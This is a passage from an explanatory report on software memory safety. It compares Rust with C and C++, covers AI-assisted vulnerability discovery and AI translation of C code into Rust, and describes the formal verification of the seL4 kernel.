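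The bigger problem is that old C++ and new Rust differ in more than language. The C and C++ figure covers many years of code, some of which predates today's fuzzers. Teams may also have chosen Rust for the components that suited it best. A fair test would compare Rust and C++ that the same engineers wrote in the same years for similar purposes.

Google came close to such a test when it compared how often teams rolled back Rust and C++ changes, meaning they withdrew them after they caused trouble. It compared changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom work in both languages. For medium and large changes, the rollback rate in Rust was about a quarter of the rate in C++. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. These differences are much smaller than the thousandfold difference in memory errors, as expected if the Rust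 compiler prevents almost all memory errors but helps only modestly with other mistakes.

### Why flaws grow rarer in old code

Android's memory errors declined without a general rewrite. Help Net Security's *The number of Android memory safety vulnerabilities has tumbled, and here's why* reports that Google based its decision to leave the old code alone on a simulation, which relied on a study of how long vulnerabilities survive. Google (2024) reports that vulnerabilities decay exponentially, so people find and fix roughly the same fraction of the remaining ones each year.

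If vulnerabilities last *λ* years on average, the fraction that remains after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*λ*). With an average lifetime of four years, for example, half are gone after 2.8 years and 8% remain after ten. A hundred thousand lines of ten-year-old C would then contain about as many undiscovered flaws as 8,000 new lines.

This is why changing the language of new code helps so much. Suppose a team adds 100 memory errors a year, each of which survives for four years on average. The number of errors in the code base settles at 100 × 4 = 400. If the team then moves 80% of its new work to Rust, it adds only 20 errors a year, and the number falls towards 80. After five years it is about 170, although nobody has rewritten anything and the amount of C++ is still growing. In Google's simulation, too, the amount of memory-unsafe code grew while vulnerabilities fell.

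By this reasoning, a team that writes 100,000 new lines in Rust instead of C++ avoids about 12 times as many flaws as one that rewrites 100,000 lines of ten-year-old C++. The first team also does much less extra work, because it had to write the new code anyway.

### Old flaws that models have found

In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security. A single flaw this old is compatible with exponential decay. If the average lifetime is four years, about one flaw in 850 would survive that long. Programmers have introduced many thousands of vulnerabilities into widely used software, so we should expect some of them to be this old.

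The hundreds of flaws that models found in Firefox are a stronger challenge. Researchers can measure a vulnerability's lifetime only after somebody has found it. If a program contains flaws that no existing tool or person can find, these don't appear in the data, and the decline in new reports makes the code look cleaner than it is. The 271 fixes in Firefox 150 suggest that many such flaws had built up.

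The average lifetime of a flaw thus depends on how well people search, and better models shorten it. If maintainers fix what the models find, old C code becomes cleaner sooner and there is less reason to rewrite it. But if the reports wait unfixed while attackers run similar models, the code becomes more dangerous than its age suggests.

Google could still be right to deal with new code first, unless models find nearly as many flaws per line in ten-year-old code as in code from the last year or two. Lists of remarkable old bugs can't settle the question, because they don't show how much old code the model searched to find them.

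Google does replace some old code. According to Vander Stoep, Chromium's parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts are now in Rust. Any website can send data to these parsers, so even a rare flaw in them is very useful to an attacker. Whether other old components are worth rewriting depends partly on the cost.

### What Rust does not prevent

Some memory errors would survive even a complete rewrite in Rust. Google (2022) sorted 100 recent high-severity Chrome bugs by cause. In the process that displays web pages, the largest group was logic errors in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. V8 translates JavaScript into machine code while the page is open, and it leaves out checks that its analysis marks as unnecessary. If that analysis wrongly treats an index as always within an array's bounds, the machine code can read or write outside the array. An engine written in Rust could have the same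 flaw, because the Rust compiler checks the engine but not the machine code that the engine generates.

In other cases, Rust would catch a "logic error". The CVE entry for the December flaw in Android's video decoder describes a logic error that leads to an out-of-bounds write. In safe Rust, the same mistake would have stopped the decoder before the write. The share of flaws that a language removes therefore depends on how each bug causes harm, which short catalogue descriptions don't always make clear.

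Crashes and slow processing also remain. A post on an Openwall security mailing list (2026) describes 63 confirmed flaws that an AI-assisted search found in Rust projects. Some let untrusted input crash the program. Others let a small input use a huge amount of computing time, for instance because an input ten times as long takes a hundred times as long to process. The count includes only flaws that the search reproduced in the real software.

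The same search found integer truncation that reached unsafe code. Suppose a program converts a length of 4,294,967,306 to a 32-bit integer. The value is too large to fit, so the program keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2^32, which is 10. Rust permits this conversion, and it causes no memory error on its own. But if the program reserves 10 bytes and unsafe code then copies data of the original length into them, the buffer overflows.

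Some file-handling errors have nothing to do with memory. corrode, a Rust consultancy, reviewed an audit of basic system tools written in Rust. The largest group of bugs arose when a tool checked a file path in one step and used it in the next. Suppose a tool with administrator rights checks that a path leads to a harmless temporary file, then opens the path for writing. Between the two steps, an attacker who controls the folder can replace the file with a link to the system's password file, and the tool overwrites that instead. The mistake is easy to make because many functions in Rust's standard library look up the path again each time. Because of such bugs, Ubuntu 26.04 kept the older GNU tools, written in C, for copying, moving and deleting files.

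Anthropic's comparison of methods for finding logic bugs, published in December, also included bugs in Rust code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports that 8 of the 21 historical bugs in the test came from image-png, a library that decodes and encodes PNG images. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 when it reviewed only the source code, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to follow. Stating the rule in writing greatly helped it find logic errors, whatever the language.

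David Weston of Microsoft draws a similar conclusion, according to SiliconANGLE. He wants companies to put the productivity they gain from AI into memory-safe code, and to use formal verification at their most critical boundaries to address the flaws that a safe language doesn't remove.

### Unsafe code and foreign libraries

About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in blocks marked as unsafe. If these lines were as prone to memory errors as Android's old C and C++, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, but Google has found one. Vander Stoep suggests this may be because most of Rust's checks still apply inside an unsafe block, programmers can keep the block small enough to reason about, and reviewers examine it with extra care.

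Much of the remaining danger nevertheless lies in unsafe code. The project behind Lean reports that unsafe code accounts for two thirds of the vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem. If that is right, and unsafe code makes up 4% of the code there too, a line of it is nearly 50 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as a line of safe Rust. This is compatible with Google's result, because a line of unsafe Rust can be much riskier than a line of safe Rust and still much safer than a line of old C.

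Calls to libraries in other languages are a particular weak point. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) searched such calls for undefined behaviour, which means operations whose results the language does not define. Three of the bugs it found were in libraries that averaged more than 10,000 downloads a day, and one was in a library that the Rust project maintains. Many of the bugs broke Rust's rules about which parts of a program may use the same memory at the same time. A project that replaces its C code gradually will have many of these calls for years.

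### Memory errors in Rust's own libraries

Almost every Rust program relies on Rust's core and standard libraries, which provide basics such as lists, text and file access. Much of the standard library uses unsafe code internally but gives programmers a safe way to call it. In November 2026 Microsoft's FORGE Lab reported several memory-safety bugs in these libraries, which it found with Hyenas, a research version of Microsoft's AI vulnerability scanner. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, groups the bugs into three patterns of misplaced trust and explains that in some cases a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger undefined behaviour.

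The first is assuming that other code won't panic. A panic is how Rust stops after an error, and it normally frees the program's data in the process. Suppose a library function is rearranging a list and two positions briefly hold the same item. If the function calls a user-supplied comparison at that moment and the comparison panics, the clean-up may free the item twice, so the library has to be safe even when interrupted halfway.

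The second pattern is assuming that the user's code is correct. For example, a library function might get a collection's length, reserve space for that many items and copy them without further checks. If a faulty collection gives its length as five but supplies six items, the function writes out of bounds, even though the collection's author made only an ordinary mistake in safe Rust.

In the third pattern, the library trusts the underlying system. For example, it might ask the operating system to fill a 100-byte buffer, and the system might report that it wrote 120 bytes. If the library accepts this number, it will treat 20 bytes beyond the buffer as valid data. Bae thinks AI tools have only recently become able to find bugs at the boundary between the library and the operating system, whereas the first two patterns are familiar to Rust experts but still hard to avoid.

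These findings weaken the claim that safe Rust can't cause a memory error, but they don't show that Rust's libraries are as prone to memory errors as C's. Under Rust's rules, a library has a bug if any safe program could corrupt memory by calling it, even if no real program does. A C library usually isn't considered buggy in this situation, because C programmers are expected to call it correctly. Kobzol (2026) therefore warns in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* against judging the two languages by their CVE counts.

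Rust's compiler has similar bugs. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude found several dozen cases in which the compiler accepts code that breaks Rust's guarantees. One is a five-line program in safe Rust that selects an item from an array, frees the array while working out the item's position, and then reads the freed memory. The error had been in the compiler since 2019, and about 178 similar issues were open in early December. Another, reported in October, was 11 years old. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) says the Rust project thinks only deliberately malicious code could exploit it. An attacker who only sends data to a Rust program can't choose its source code, so the bug mainly matters to people who compile strangers' Rust code and rely on the compiler to keep it harmless.

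## What does it cost to move old C and C++ code to a safe language?

AI models can now translate C into Rust for a few cents a line or less, whereas one industry estimate for rewriting by hand is about $1,000 a line. Translation is only part of the cost, because somebody also has to show that the new program behaves like the old one, and the old program's users have to switch.

### What C leaves out

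A C function that takes a pointer receives the address of some memory and very little else. Consider this declaration:

```c
void store(char *p);
```

A character pointer passed to a C function may point to one character or a million, or it may be null, which usually means there is no data. The function may free the memory, keep the address for later, or do neither. C programmers work out which applies from comments, convention or the rest of the program. Rust has separate types for these cases. `&[u8]` is a borrowed run of bytes that carries its own length, `Option<&[u8]>` is the same but may be absent, and `Box<[u8]>` transfers ownership, so the receiver becomes responsible for freeing the memory. A translator must choose one, and the choice affects every other function that uses the data.

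The code that shows what a C structure holds may be far from the structure's definition. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, give an example from their work at Intel of a structure with a field of type `void *`, which can point to anything. Only a function elsewhere in the program shows that the field holds a particular kind of hash table. If a translator guesses wrong about such a structure, the mistake may not surface until the translator reaches the functions that use it, and much of the finished work then has to change.

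A poor choice of type can also lose information. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, found this in an AI translation of libcsv, a library that reads comma-separated data. With one option switched on, the C library passes a null pointer for an empty field without quotation marks. The Rust version used a type that can't be null, so it couldn't distinguish `a,,b` from `a,"",b`.

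C2Rust, a rule-based translator, avoids these decisions. It turns each C pointer into a raw pointer, an address without Rust's usual guarantees, and marks the code that uses it as unsafe. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) shows C2Rust turning a three-line C program that greets the user by name into more than 30 lines of largely unsafe Rust, which still crashes if the user gives no name. The faulty parser with the 64-byte buffer would also still overflow after this translation, because the Rust code would make the same copy with the same unchecked length.

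Converting old code into the kind of Rust that a Rust programmer would write requires a redesign, and C++ can be harder to redesign than C. Kling (2026) explains in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* that the Ladybird browser's developers rejected Rust in 2024 because it is a poor fit for C++'s deep class hierarchies. In February 2026, they decided to rewrite parts of the browser in Rust. Most published measurements of AI translation are for C, so they may understate the difficulty of translating C++.

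### The price of rewriting by hand

There are few good records of what human rewrites cost. Wallach quotes the industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. At that rate, an engineer who costs $200,000 a year would finish 200 lines a year, less than one per working day. The estimate must therefore either include a great deal of testing and deployment or be too high.

*The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says that rewriting even a moderately sized C program in Rust would typically take Rust experts several person-years. It also says that partially introducing Rust into the Linux kernel took thousands of engineer-hours and cost millions of dollars. Even at a tenth of the industry estimate, nobody was going to pay to rewrite a library that volunteers maintain.

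### TRACTOR

DARPA, the US military's research agency, is trying to automate the work through a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust). The programme aims to produce code of the quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would write (DARPA, *TRACTOR*). Six teams started in June 2025. One of them, a group from four universities, received $5 million (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*).

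MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the teams' translators. In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) count a translation as correct if it gives the same results as the compiled C program on every test. They stress that this measure depends on how much the tests cover and proves nothing about other inputs. For safety, they count the operations that actually need unsafe code, but this count can mislead. One team's translator produced a safe version of a function and an unsafe wrapper that should only have converted the C data and called the safe version. Instead, the wrapper did all the work itself without calling the safe version.

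The most successful translator so far is ACTOR, which Schesch and Ernst (2026) describe in *Agentic C to Rust translation*. It gives a general-purpose coding agent the C source and short instructions, and lets it decide how to proceed. In a second step, the agent writes its own tests, runs both versions and fixes any differences it finds. The table compares ACTOR with C2Rust and with a single request to GPT-5.4. The last test program, SPHINCS+, creates digital signatures and can be built in 128 configurations.

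| Translator | Other test programs passed | SPHINCS+ configurations passed | Unsafe share of the Rust code |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2Rust | 204 of 210 | 0 of 128 | 70% |
| ACTOR | 197 of 210 | 128 of 128 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4, one request | 154 of 210 | 0 of 128 | 10% |

Schesch and Ernst give ACTOR's overall score as 325 of 338, against 204 for the mechanical translator C2Rust. All of that lead comes from SPHINCS+, where C2Rust failed every configuration because two files declared the same function in conflicting ways. On the other 210 programs, most of them short, C2Rust did slightly better. Some of ACTOR's failures there came from behaviour arguably better than the original's, such as reading a long line in full where the C program cut it off.

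The 50% unsafe share mostly reflects what the benchmark requires. Nearly three quarters of its programs are libraries that unmodified C programs must be able to call, so the Rust versions have to accept and return C pointers, which takes unsafe code. On another benchmark, CRUST-Bench, the translator could use ordinary Rust interfaces, and Schesch and Ernst measured an unsafe share of only 1%. ACTOR passed the tests for 56 of 87 projects there, or 82 when it could see the tests. In most of the cases that made the difference, the tests required behavior that the C program didn't have, and only five of them were translation bugs.

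Intel's translator, IDEAS, generates a Rust core in which the compiler forbids unsafe code, then adds thin unsafe wrappers for C programs to call. Developers can delete the wrappers once every caller is in Rust. On TRACTOR's second set of programs, Arvinte and Cornelius report that 75 of 80 projects passed all their tests.

Larger programs are harder to translate. When DARPA's evaluators tried six translators on a version of libgit2, a library of about 100,000 lines that handles Git repositories, only ACTOR's output was close to correct. Intel ran a separate trial on a program built from libgit2, with 112,000 lines of C, and withheld the existing tests. The model translated about 4,600 functions, data structures and variables for about $2,500, or 55 cents each on average. The translated program compiled and contained no unsafe code. Its help command worked, but the command that shows who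 last changed each line of a file crashed immediately.

Repairing it took a developer eight hours and $6.50 in model fees. In one place, the program compared two memory addresses instead of the data stored there. The model had also left several file operations as empty placeholders that compiled but did nothing. After the repairs, the official benchmark script ran without crashing, and the command that had failed gave exactly the right output on one large repository. That's impressive for a day's work, but these two checks cover only a little of what the program can do.

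### Errors that the tests missed

Hassnain took translations from 11 published AI systems, including ACTOR, and ran each one and the original C program on the same generated inputs. A difference counted only if the C program's behaviour was well defined for that input. All 11 systems had released faulty translations, with 160 separate defects in total. Of these faulty translations, 86 had passed the systems' own checks, and in 81 of those cases the published check had never compared the two programs on an input that would expose the fault.

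One of the 86 accepted translations is of a function that computes hexagonal numbers. The C function returns *n*(2*n* − 1), which is 15 when *n* is 3, while the Rust function returns *n*², which is 9. The system's developers used a model checker, which examines all inputs within a limit, but a set-up mistake kept it from reaching the step that compared the two results. The set-up also limited the C version to the inputs 0 and 1, where both formulas give the same answer, so the comparison would have passed even if it had run.

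Another AI translation changed how the basic tool `tail` behaves. A user who asked for the last three bytes of a file got the last three lines. The Rust code read the option correctly but stored it in a new variable that the rest of the program never used. This mistake causes no memory error and breaks no rule that the Rust compiler enforces.

ACTOR did better than these examples suggest, but 36 of the 149 translations that Hassnain tested had a defect. ACTOR had counted 26 of those 36 as correct. More than half of the 26 differed from the original only in how they read numbers. For example, C accepts a number with a leading space, but the usual Rust function rejects it. Many users would never notice, but a script that relies on the old behaviour could stop working.

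Some of the 11 systems date from 2024 and used much weaker models than today's, so newer translators should make fewer mistakes. The defect count is still a minimum, because the new tests miss some errors. When Hassnain planted errors in correct translations, the tests caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the system.

Models can also write the missing tests. Intel asked Claude Mythos Preview to write tests for 68 small C libraries, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. The tests reached a median of 91% of the branches and were as useful to the translator as tests written by experts. However, a test can reach every branch and still try the wrong values, as in the hexagonal numbers example.

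### Google's rewrite of giflib

Google has put an AI translation into service. A Taiwanese news report, 何's *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (2026), describes how Google engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils used Gemini, the company's AI model, to translate giflib, a C library of about 3,000 lines that reads GIF images, into Rust.

The engineers first gave Gemini the C code and asked for equivalent Rust. They kept the original library's function names so that existing C programs could call the new library in the same way. They had to correct the first version by hand, especially where the Rust code exchanged pointers with C. Gemini had trouble determining which side owned a piece of memory and how long it had to stay allocated, which C doesn't record.

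The team then built a harness, a test program that compared the old and new libraries by passing the same file to both and checking that the resulting images matched bit for bit. It processed more than 30 million real GIF files. When the images differed, Gemini revised the Rust code and the harness ran again.

Real files are mostly well formed, but attackers send malformed ones, so the team also used differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new code on each generated input and compares their behavior. Ordinary fuzzing detects little besides crashes, but here any difference in output is a sign of a fault in one version or the other. The old program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. However, this method misses a logic error in the old program if the new one copies it.

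The fuzzer ran for six days, tried 200 million inputs and found two faults in the original C code. One was an unusual case in the decompression routine, and the other was an out-of-bounds write that an earlier patch had introduced. Outside researchers later reported the out-of-bounds write publicly, but Google's systems were already running the Rust version by then and weren't affected.

The design of the harness matters. Runtime Verification used the same technique on a Linux kernel parser with a known vulnerability. The parser first counts the items in its input to decide how much memory to reserve, then reads them in. The vulnerability came from a mismatch between these two steps. A harness that skipped the count and gave the parser a large buffer would have removed the vulnerability, so the team kept both steps.

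Testing with two hundred million inputs may still miss a rare case, such as the image that triggered the CGIF flaw by filling a table. The same kind of mistake in giflib's new version would probably cause a wrong image or a crash instead of a memory error, unless it reached the unsafe code at the boundary with C.

The Rust library runs about as fast as the old one. Google used to decode images in a sandbox, an isolated process with little access to the rest of the system. It has now removed the sandbox, which shortened the longest delays but also took away a second layer of protection against bugs in the remaining unsafe code.

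At ACTOR's rate of about $2 per thousand lines of Rust, the model fees for a library this size would be less than $10. Most of the cost must have been the engineers' time and the computers that ran the comparisons. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translation still needs human oversight.

### A hundred million lines

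IFP's Great Refactor proposal would create a non-profit to rewrite 100 million lines of the most important open-source libraries in Rust before 2030. The non-profit would choose libraries that many programs depend on, that have few maintainers and that have enough tests to check a translation. It would need about $100 million over five years, around 70% of which would pay for expert staff.

A budget of $1 a line looks high compared with what recent projects have spent. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* that one programmer has published a Rust version of curl and claims to have spent $8,600 on it.

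| Work | Lines of original code | Cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by hand, industry estimate | 1 billion | $1 trillion | $1,000 |
| The Great Refactor, planned | 100 million | $100 million | $1 |
| curl, claimed | 185,000 | $8,600 | 4.6 cents |
| Intel's libgit2 trial | 112,000 | $2,500 | 2.3 cents |
| ACTOR on the TRACTOR programs | 45,000 | $93 | 0.2 cents |

The last three rows leave out most of the human work, which the Great Refactor's budget would mainly pay for. If 50 engineers worked for five years, each would still be responsible for about 1,700 lines every working day. Nobody can review unfamiliar code that fast, so the project would have to rely on automatic comparison for nearly everything. IFP acknowledges that human review has become the main bottleneck and that even extensive tests may not establish that two libraries are equivalent.

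The proposal's expected savings of about $2 billion are based on the assumptions that 0.5% of vulnerabilities are exploited, that each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million on average, and that each repair costs $3,000. Each memory error avoided would then save 0.005 × $4.8 million + $3,000 = $27,000. To save $2 billion, the rewrite would have to prevent about 74,000 memory errors, or 740 per million lines.

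That is close to Android's historical rate of 1,000 per million lines of C and C++, but the historical rate includes flaws already found and fixed. If flaws last four years on average, ten-year-old code retains only about 8% of them. The saving would then fall to about $160 million, and if only half of the users switched to the new libraries, it would be $80 million, less than the project costs. The saving could also be larger, because about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities are exploited, nearly three times the rate that IFP assumes, and AI bug hunters keep finding flaws in old code that looked clean. Depending on which libraries are chosen, the project could save many times its cost or fail to recover it.

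Parsers, which turn untrusted input into a program's internal data, are a reasonable place to start. Wallach says hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80% of CVE entries for C and C++. Parsers also suit Google's method, since they take a file and produce a result that a machine can compare.

### Keeping a rewrite alive

Stenberg, who leads the curl project, is unimpressed by the two Rust versions of his program that appeared in 2026. He points out that the AI had exceptionally good material to work from: thorough documentation, thousands of tests and hundreds of applications that use the library. While the agents spent about three weeks turning 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust, the original project fixed about 200 bugs, including a few vulnerabilities, and the copy has none of those fixes.

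A model could presumably also translate each new fix, since curl changes only about 11 times a day. The harder problem is who would be responsible for the translated code. A company that builds curl into its products relies on people who know the code, respond to vulnerability reports and have kept the library's interface stable for decades, and a new project can't show that it will do the same.

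Stenberg also doubts the benefit. Of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed by mid-November 2026, a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14, or 17%. He has an obvious interest in the C version, and the count doesn't show whether those 14 were the most dangerous. Still, 17% is far below the 70% usually quoted for C programs, and a faithful translation would have kept the other 67 vulnerabilities.

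Owners who decide to switch can avoid the problem of two competing versions. Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, was 535,000 lines of Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer much as C does. Its developers had just fixed use-after-free errors and out-of-bounds writes in a single release, although they already tested every change with memory checks and fuzzed the program around the clock (Bun, 2026). Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, then had an early version of Claude Fable 5 rewrite it in Rust. The work took 11 days, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). Anthropic owns Bun and used the rewrite to promote its products.

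Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, criticised Bun's release of a million lines of Rust that no person had reviewed. He asked why Bun's tests hadn't caught the bugs in the old code if they were good enough to show that the new code is safe (机器之心, *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒*, 2026). Part of the answer is that the Rust compiler checks for memory errors that tests miss. But only the tests check for logic errors, and the new code lacks the years of use in which people found such errors in the old code.

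Anthropic had a similar experience when it moved one of its main services from Python to Rust to make it faster. *Anthropic's Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives* (Smith, 2026) concludes that generating the code was easier than proving that it worked.

Some rewrites fail for more ordinary reasons. *Rewriting in Rust* (Maćkowski and Grzelak, 2026) mentions larger program files, devices that Rust doesn't support well and awkward connections to other languages. An earlier attempt to build hyper, a Rust library for web traffic, into curl also had problems. Maćkowski and Grzelak recommend replacing a program piece by piece in almost every case.

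### Rust tools in Ubuntu

The developers of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, have been testing a switch to Rust on real users. They are replacing the GNU tools, the basic commands for handling files and text, with Rust versions that aim to behave identically. People wrote these replacements over several years, so they are weak evidence about AI translation, but the problems of switching are the same.

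Ubuntu 26.04 kept the C versions of the commands for copying, moving and deleting files because of the file-path errors described earlier, but Ubuntu 26.10 switched those three commands to Rust as well. Botmonster Tech counts 44 security advisories for the Rust tools, none of them about memory errors.

The language did what its supporters promised, but the rewritten tools still had 44 security problems. The GNU tools are decades old, and people had probably found most of their flaws long ago, so the replacement may have made Ubuntu less secure for a while. The trade-off in security should improve as people fix the new errors. It would have been better from the start for a newer program or one more exposed to attack, such as an image decoder that opens files from strangers.

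### Containing memory errors without a rewrite

Developers can also leave a program in C or C++ and make its memory errors less harmful, for example by adding bounds checks. In C, a programmer can annotate a pointer with the name of the variable that holds its buffer's length, and a suitable compiler then inserts a check before each access. In C++, many programs use standard containers that already store their length, so developers can often turn on the checks with a compiler setting. An attempt to write past the end of the 64-byte buffer would then stop the program, much as in Rust.

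Google DeepMind's CodeMender, an AI agent introduced in October 2025, does some of this work automatically. Besides patching individual flaws, it has added length annotations, which the compiler uses to insert bounds checks, to parts of libwebp, an image library that attackers had exploited two years earlier. The library is still in C and has the same maintainers, so users receive the changes as a normal update. But bounds checks don't prevent use-after-free errors, which account for half of the serious memory errors in Chromium. An annotation with the wrong length can also make the program stop on valid input.

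Sandboxing limits what a component can reach, since an attacker may take it over. It works for code in any language, even when the source is unavailable. Chrome has long relied on it, but Wallach observes that Chrome still has security problems. Developers first have to divide the program into parts that can run separately, and each sandbox uses extra time and memory, as Google's experience with giflib shows.

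Hardware can check memory accesses too. Recent Apple processors attach a four-bit tag to each block of memory and to the pointers that should reach it, and halt the program when the two tags differ. With 16 possible tags, a stray pointer would match by chance about one time in 16 if the tags were random. An attacker who guesses wrong crashes the program, which warns the defender. CHERI, a more thorough design, stores each buffer's limits in the pointer and checks them exactly.

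Okhravi and colleagues argue that decades of such measures have made attacks harder without eliminating memory errors, and that the remedy is safer languages. But some code can't move entirely to safe Rust. Firmware, the software built into a device, has to control hardware directly, and Arvinte and Cornelius recommend memory tagging as an extra layer of protection for it. New processors don't protect machines people already own, which Wallach calls the main difficulty with hardware protection.

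## What have verified kernels and compilers shown?

Experts working by hand have proved correct an operating-system kernel, seL4, and most of a C compiler, CompCert. In the tests and staged attacks published so far, nobody has broken the proved parts of either. But both are small programs with a stable purpose, and their developers designed them for proof from the start. Apart from some cryptographic code, very few other programs have comparable proofs.

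### Three descriptions of one kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Sandboxing depends on the kernel to keep a process away from everything else. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and much of it, including the device drivers, runs inside the kernel. A microkernel leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs and does only what they can't do for themselves, such as dividing up memory and passing messages. seL4 is a microkernel with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

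*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. For example, to schedule what runs next, the abstract specification lets the kernel pick any task that is ready to run, or an idle task. The executable specification below it has the kernel keep a queue for each priority and search from the highest down. The C code implements this search with arrays and pointers.

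The team then proved in Isabelle that each level does only what the level above permits, a relationship known as refinement. They defined a relation *R* that matches states of the C program with states of the specification. Suppose *R* matches a program state *s* with a specification state *σ*. Whenever the program can move from *s* to *s*′, the team had to show that the specification allows a move from *σ* to some *σ*′ that *R* matches with *s*′. If the program and the specification start out matched, they stay matched after every step, so the C code never does anything that the specification rules out.

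The proof covers the case where other programs on the machine are hostile and do anything they like to the memory they can reach. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, loops forever or overflows a buffer, whatever those programs do.

Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that every operation must preserve. Some of the hardest ensure that the kernel can safely reuse memory. Unsafe reuse leads to use-after-free errors in other C programs.

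In seL4, a program needs a capability, an unforgeable permission, to use any object that the kernel manages. The kernel records in a tree which capabilities came from which. One invariant is that every object in use has a capability somewhere. Another is that any capability for an object inside a block of memory descends from the capability for the whole block. If the block's capability has no descendants, the block can't contain any object in use, and the kernel can reuse it. The kernel can therefore quickly check one place in the tree instead of searching the whole system, and the proof establishes that this is always safe.

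### Isolation and machine code

Klein and colleagues accept the cynical objection that such a proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as its specification. But the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code and much easier to reason about, so the team went on to prove that the specification has the security properties people want from a kernel.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, explains the two main security properties. Integrity means that nobody can change data without permission, and confidentiality means that nobody can read it without permission. *Closing the gap*, a 2013 post on the microkerneldude blog, explains how the team made confidentiality precise. Two runs of the system start out identical except for a secret value belonging to program A. If program B can't tell the runs apart, it can't learn the secret.

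Integrity carries over from the specification to the C code automatically, but confidentiality doesn't. Suppose the specification lets the scheduler choose either of two tasks, and the C code picks the first when a secret bit is 0 and the second when it is 1. The code refines the specification because both choices are allowed, but anyone who sees which task runs learns the bit. The team had to remove such choices from the specification and repair the existing proofs, which took about 1.5 person-years.

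The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache handling and hardware were correct. The team later removed the need to trust the compiler by building tools that compare the machine code produced by GCC, an ordinary compiler, with the meaning the proof gives the C code. According to Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, this comparison found no real compiler errors in seL4, but it did find small differences between the team's reading of C and the compiler's, which took some effort to remove.

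The security proofs do not cover timing. A program might still learn something about a secret from how long another operation takes.

### What the proof cost

Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20 person-years. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, more than 20 lines for every line of C.

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design and code | 2.2 |
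| Proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proof that the C code meets the specification | 11 |
| Integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Link to machine code | 2 |

The security proofs took little effort because the team could reason about the specification instead of the C code. The integrity proof needed only about seven months of one person's time.

In 2014 Klein and colleagues put the cost of the kernel and its correctness proof at $362 a line, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for software certified to EAL6. EAL6 is the second-highest level of the Common Criteria security standard and gives weaker assurance than their proof. They forecast that a team reusing the tools and experience from the project could build and prove a similar kernel in eight person-years, twice what a standard cost model predicts for ordinary development. The first attempt took nearly six times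 the effort the model predicts, and *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, a later paper by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, gives a factor of about five.

Verifying the C code also uncovered 144 defects, in addition to 16 found through student projects and work on a version for Intel processors before the main verification began. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification. For example, the code compared a value with zero to check whether no interrupt was waiting, although the hardware uses 255 to indicate this. Some of these simple mistakes could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability.

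### A helicopter with an attacker on board

DARPA's HACMS programme tested whether seL4 could protect a real vehicle, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Its mission computer had to run older and proprietary software that nobody planned to verify. The developers put this software in virtual machines running Linux, separated it from critical functions such as flight planning, and used seL4 to control which parts could communicate.

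The programme's red team, a group of experts hired to attack the system, started with full control of a Linux virtual machine on the helicopter, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. Klein and colleagues report that the team could not break out of the virtual machine or disturb the rest of the helicopter. The same team had successfully attacked the original versions of the programme's test vehicles. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, DARPA invited the public to take over a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded.

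A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge, but it can test the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes an accurate hardware model and a correct configuration, and the red team was free to look for mistakes in both. The comparison with the original vehicles is less informative because the developers had also divided the software into isolated parts, so an unverified microkernel might have stopped the same attack. But unverified microkernels are not reliably secure. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points to critical vulnerabilities in the commercial systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx.

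The trial is encouraging for anyone with a lot of old code, because a proof covering fewer than 10,000 lines of code limited the damage that a hijacked copy of Linux could do. Linux itself still had all its flaws, which would matter to anyone whose data was inside the virtual machine.

### New processors and new features

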